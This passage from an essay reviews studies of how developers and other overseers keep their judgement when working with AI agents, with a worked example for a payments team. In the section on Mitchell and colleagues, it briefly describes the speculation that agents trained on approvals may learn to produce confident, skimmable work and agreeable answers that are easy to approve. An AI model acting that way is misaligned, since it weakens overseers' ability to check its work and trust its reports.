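In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before they accept an AI system's suggestion. For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and explained them, but failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals.

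In the simplest designs, people saw the suggestion straight away. Of the other three, one had them make their own choice first and then let them revise it, one made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and one made them click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
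|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, people using these designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Deciding first was not clearly better than waiting or clicking. The experiment is therefore good evidence for making people pause, but not for written commitments in particular.

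Buçinca and colleagues report that the forcing designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than others. When the AI was wrong, these people got the whole replacement right 11% of the time with a forcing design and 2% without one. For everyone else the figures were about 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by a similar amount at picking the ingredient to remove, so whether the designs helped one group more depends on the measure.

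The researchers also say that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The average ratings don't show this clearly. Asked whether they would like to use the system often, people gave the forcing designs 3.6 out of 5 and the simpler ones 3.8, a difference that may again be chance. Working without AI scored only 3.1. The main evidence that people disliked the forcing designs is a correlation between liking a system more and doing worse when it was wrong.

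Nobody retested the participants without AI, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first teaches people anything. It might teach them something if they look closely at why their answer differed from the AI's. For example, before opening the refund change, the shop's developer could write down what the program should do if the card processor doesn't reply, and compare that with what the agent wrote.

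### Explaining code before it goes in

Better evidence on learning comes from an experiment with beginners in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026). The paper uses "epistemic debt" to mean the gap between what a person's code does and what the person understands of it. Sankaranarayanan gave 78 novices, mostly students, 90 minutes to build a course-selection web application using a framework that was new to them.

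One group worked without AI, and another could use an AI assistant freely. A third had the same assistant but had to explain each substantial piece of generated code before adding it to the program. A second AI model graded the explanation from 1 to 5. If it scored below 3, usually because it just restated the code, the person got guiding questions and had to try again. People needed 2.4 attempts on average.

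Sankaranarayanan then took the AI away and put a bug in each participant's program. The program no longer waited for the server's reply, so a course could appear on the user's list and then vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix it.

| | No AI | Unrestricted AI | AI with required explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the finished program | 65% | 92% | 89% |
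| Average building time | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Repaired the fault without AI | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

Requiring explanations added about 17 minutes to the work and raised the repair rate from 23% to 62%. The groups were small, so the true gain is uncertain, but it is probably between about 14 and 63 percentage points. The six people who succeeded after using AI freely had asked it for explanations about ten times as often as those who failed. Shen and Tamkin's participants also did better when they asked questions.

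However, the test may have favoured the group that had to explain its code. The standard question was how the code "handles state updates", and the fault was a mistake in handling state updates. The people who answered it had practised for this fault, and might have done no better with one in, say, the search function. The group without AI also had less complete programs, so they may have had less code to search. Everyone took the test straight after building and knew what was going wrong on the screen, while an overseer who reviews the refund change has no such hint.

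At first, 72% of the third group found the explanations annoying or an obstacle. A shop trying this would probably have to limit it to code where mistakes are expensive, such as calls to the card processor.

### Lessons that wait in a queue

In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) think learning should not interrupt the work. Programmers used to learn a lot by accident while searching for answers, and the researchers want coding agents to restore some of that learning. They think a lesson should concern the code at hand, draw on the agent's reasons for writing it, and appear only when the developer has time and probably has something to learn. It should also suit what the developer already knows and end with a check that the developer understood.

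Their prototype, SHIELD, works alongside Claude Code. For every change, the agent records its reasons, the alternatives it considered and its confidence. SHIELD compares the ideas involved with a map of what the developer knows. It can build the initial map from code the developer wrote by hand. If it finds a likely gap, it queues a question for the developer. A poor answer leads to a short lesson and another question.

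In an example from payments, an agent changes how a program retries failed messages, so that it waits longer after each failure and varies the wait at random. SHIELD prompts the developer to explain the main idea, rates the answer as partly right and offers a lesson.

This design is still a proposal. Mehra and colleagues report promising feedback from coworkers at Accenture but have not yet run their planned user studies. Developers can also easily ignore an optional queue, perhaps especially when they have fifty changes to review. Because SHIELD takes its topics from the agent's own account, it may also miss whatever the agent overlooked. For example, if the agent never considered that a retry could pay a customer twice, the developer may get a good lesson on waiting times but none on double payments.

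### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities it requires. An overseer needs to stay alert, question what the agent says and know the work. Like Bainbridge, they expect these abilities to weaken without practice, which approving finished work seldom provides. As the abilities weaken, the overseer approves more readily. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train new agents on them, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries that people can skim, and this would make the next overseer's job even harder.

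The last step is speculative, and the researchers call the loop "potential". The evidence for the earlier steps is mixed. Doctors in Poland found fewer growths after AI was introduced, but doctors in Norway showed no clear decline. Much of the other evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who used AI to write or answer questions, not people who checked an agent's work. Careful checking might teach people something. The argument is more convincing as a warning about overseers who approve things all day without learning whether their decisions were right.

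Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies. Five of them bear most directly on practice and judgement:

| Design | How it should help | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | The AI's answer can't become the starting point, and there is a record to check later | Tested with simple AI suggestions, but not for learning |
| Planted errors | A miss is direct evidence of weaker judgement, and can lead to a break, a different task or retraining | Airports use a version for baggage screeners; only proposed for agents |
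| Regular unassisted work | People keep the skill they need to judge the agent's work | Only proposed for agents |
| Rotation between tasks, or between work with and without AI | People get a rest and don't grow used to relying on the agent | Only proposed for agents |
| Separated roles | The reviewer has nothing to gain from approving | Only proposed for agents |

Unassisted work is the only one of these designs that gives practice by itself. Recorded views and planted errors can also teach people, but only if somebody tells them how they did. Rotation and separated roles protect a reviewer's attention and motives. Rotation could hinder learning, since a developer who moves to another product every month may never build the understanding of one program that Naur thought so important.

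Planted errors, rotation and separated roles don't depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired. An organisation could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start changing how they review to satisfy the measure.

They also answer three objections. One is that the harm is modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to read, whereas an agent needs their permission to act, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This reply would be stronger if it relied less on people's own reports of losing focus.

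Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but these are not enough to solve the problem. A person has to think critically to use an explanation, and no screen design can prevent fatigue during a long session or give overseers knowledge they lack.

Others expect well-aligned AI systems to make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that laws require oversight now. They add that people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers, so training on users' ratings could make agents harder to oversee.

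### Trainees who mostly watched

A new machine can remove the practice that people used to get at work, as happened in surgery. For *Shadow Learning*, Beane (2018) spent two years comparing how trainees learned traditional and robotic surgery at five hospitals, and interviewed people at 13 others. In traditional surgery, trainees learned by taking on more and more of the operation. This stopped working with the robot because a senior surgeon can control it without a trainee's help. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice".

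A few trainees learned robotic surgery anyway. In a talk (transcript on Amara), Beane says they took it up while still in medical school, which hurt their general education. They spent hundreds of extra hours on simulators and recordings, although under the rules they were supposed to learn in the operating room. They also found ways to struggle through parts of real operations with little supervision. Beane calls this shadow learning, because it bent the rules and hospitals tolerated it for the results.

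The successful trainees may have been unusually determined, so we can't easily tell how much each habit helped. Their use of simulators and recordings gives some support to the prediction view, but they also operated the robot themselves. A hospital would not want to copy the whole approach, since patients bear the risk when a beginner works with little supervision. A shop can give its beginners similar practice more safely by letting them struggle in a trial copy of the payment system.

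Some junior developers already create their own opportunities to practice. For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. Some reviewed everything the AI produced, refused to use code they didn't understand, or chose to do certain tasks by hand. One used AI only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she couldn't judge the result. Another, working on a financial project, let AI write a business rule he hadn't mastered. The client noticed an error, and the team had to undo the work.

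Bastos and Ribeiro describe a "formative paradox" in which employers now want juniors to judge code, but juniors used to learn how by writing it, and AI now takes over the writing. The interviews contain only self-reports. Nearly all the interviewees thought AI made people dependent, but nearly all denied that it had happened to them.

### When training a novice still pays

A company may also lose its reason to train people. Juniors' routine work usually covers the cost of their training, as Garicano and Rayo point out. Garicano's Silicon Continent post *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts, and so recovers the cost of training before the lawyer can leave. AI can now do much of this routine work. Without that work from juniors, a company that trains them bears the cost and may then lose them to a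 competitor.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this bargain mathematically. They define an expertise leverage ratio:

ratio = what a fully trained person produces with AI / what AI produces alone

If the ratio is above e, or about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI can make it collapse altogether. (A revised version of the paper replaces the bottom of the ratio with the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI, but keeps the threshold.)

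Suppose a trained developer with an agent produces work worth €120,000 a year, and the agent alone produces work worth €40,000. The ratio of the two is 3, so training still pays. If the agent's output rises to €50,000 and the developer's stays the same, the ratio falls to 2.4. But if the better agent also raises the developer's output to €150,000, the ratio is still 3. Better AI therefore weakens the case for training only when it raises the trained developer's output by a smaller percentage than the agent's own output.

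A simplified calculation shows where the number e can come from. Suppose an expert produces X a year, and a company keeps everything its trainee produces. The trainee can leave at any time and earn what their current knowledge is worth. To keep the trainee, the company has to hold some knowledge back until the end. If people discount future income at a rate r, a trainee with s years left will stay as long as their current output is no more than X·e^(−rs). Over T years of training, the company's total gain in today's money is

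gain = T × X × e^(−rT)

which is largest when T = 1/r. The company then does best to teach the trainee the basics at once, up to an output of X/e, or about 37% of an expert's, and the rest gradually. If AI alone produces less than X/e, this plan still works. If AI produces more, the trainee has to start from a higher level to be useful, so the company has less knowledge left to trade for work. The calculation ignores wages, the cost of teaching and the help that AI gives an expert.

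The result is theoretical and depends on companies knowing what an expert is worth. The shop may underestimate that value, because much of it lies in double refunds that a good overseer prevents and the shop never sees. The model also covers only one expert and one novice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) extends the question to a whole economy, where new technology also changes which experts novices learn from.

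GitLab's *Working with agents*, a guide for software teams, says that teams must keep their engineers growing as agents take over routine work, but it leaves the details of how to do this for a later version.

### Mentors who have to check everything

Open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and improve, often train newcomers without expecting a profit, but AI is straining their mentoring too. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on such projects with a volunteer mentor. The study draws on 194 replies on the mentors' mailing list and interviews with 15 mentors and administrators in June and July 2026.

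Mentors used to read newcomers' work to find out what they understood. Now a proposal or a first contribution may show little about the person who submitted it. One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct and later found that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Mentors responded by checking more, which left less time for teaching. One organisation withdrew from the programme because it couldn't handle the extra work.

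The mentors' rules for AI differed in how much they helped newcomers learn. Under a rule against AI-written code, mentors have to guess whether AI wrote a contribution, which one mentor called "next to impossible". A rule that contributors must understand their code is easier to enforce, because a mentor can ask them why they wrote it that way and how they checked it. Answering can also teach the newcomer something. The exchange resembles the explanations in Sankaranarayanan's experiment, except that someone who knows the project asks the questions.

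Asking contributors such questions doesn't always work. One mentor who tried it got an AI-generated reply. Some organisations therefore talk to applicants over a shared screen and watch them write code. Xing and colleagues did not interview any newcomers or measure what they learned, so the evidence that these conversations help comes from the mentors' impressions.

### Comparing ratings with a mentor

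A mentor can also give feedback on judgements that are slow to test. *Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021), an informal note by an AI researcher, applies this to choosing research problems. It can take months to find out whether an idea was good, so a researcher gets only a few results a year. Olah suggests that learners list ideas, ask a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones they disagree on. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he calls this probably the most useful of his exercises.

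The exercise works best if learners first write down their own ratings and perhaps guess the mentor's. This gives them practice at prediction with feedback, though the feedback is an opinion rather than an outcome. Olah accepts that it is worse than feedback from trying the idea, but a learner can get far more of it.

How much worse it is depends on how reliable mentors are. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced AI safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals. They agreed about which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussing them with a colleague, and to 77% in a final set of pairs that also had clearly different scores.

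A learner should therefore not worry much if a mentor gives an idea a 6 instead of a 7. A large gap that remains after discussion is more informative. Asking more than one mentor would also help the learner avoid just picking up one person's preferences. One researcher Olah quotes thinks most of his mistakes came from listening to his mentors' criticism.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the exercise improves research judgement. Olah says only that he thinks such exercises helped him and a few people he mentored. At the shop, a newcomer and an experienced payments developer could each rate ten of the agent's changes for risk and then compare ratings. They could check some of them by inspecting the code, which researchers can't do with an untried idea.

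### One week in the shop, as an illustration

A team could combine several of these designs. In this invented example, four developers each review 50 of the agent's changes a week, 200 in all. At 12 minutes per change, ordinary review takes 40 hours. The team adds five activities:

- Before opening a change, the reviewer writes down the chance that it is sound and where a fault would most likely be.
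- A colleague plants quiet faults in 10 of the 200 changes. The colleague tells the reviewer the result straight after the review and removes the fault.
- A developer who did not review the change thoroughly inspects eight approved changes to payment code and two rejected changes of any kind.
- Each developer does one small job by hand and then compares the result with the agent's version.
- The team meets to discuss wrong predictions and missed faults.

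| Activity | Calculation | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Written predictions | 200 × 1 minute | 3 h 20 min |
| Planted faults | 10 × 20 minutes | 3 h 20 min |
| Thorough inspections | 10 × 45 minutes | 7 h 30 min |
| Jobs done by hand | 4 × 2 hours | 8 h |
| Meeting | 4 people × 45 minutes | 3 h |
| Total | | 25 h 10 min |

The routine would take about 16% of the team's 160 working hours, on top of ordinary review. All the times are guesses, and nobody has tested the combination.

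The planted faults can show how well people review, but the written predictions have to be scored against the inspections and any faults that come to light later, because nobody could have foreseen where a colleague would plant a fault. Ten inspections a week would give each developer about 30 scored predictions in three months, which is enough to reveal gross overconfidence but not much more. If one in ten changes to payment code contains a quiet fault, as in the earlier example, the eight inspections of payment code each week would turn up three or four such faults a month that the team would otherwise never have heard about.

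The jobs done by hand take the most time. If 25 hours is too much, developers with years of experience in payment work could probably do one a month instead of one a week, since the evidence that their skill would fade quickly is weak. A newcomer should keep doing them every week, because the people in Shen and Tamkin's and Sankaranarayanan's experiments who handed the writing to AI often failed to learn what they would later need.
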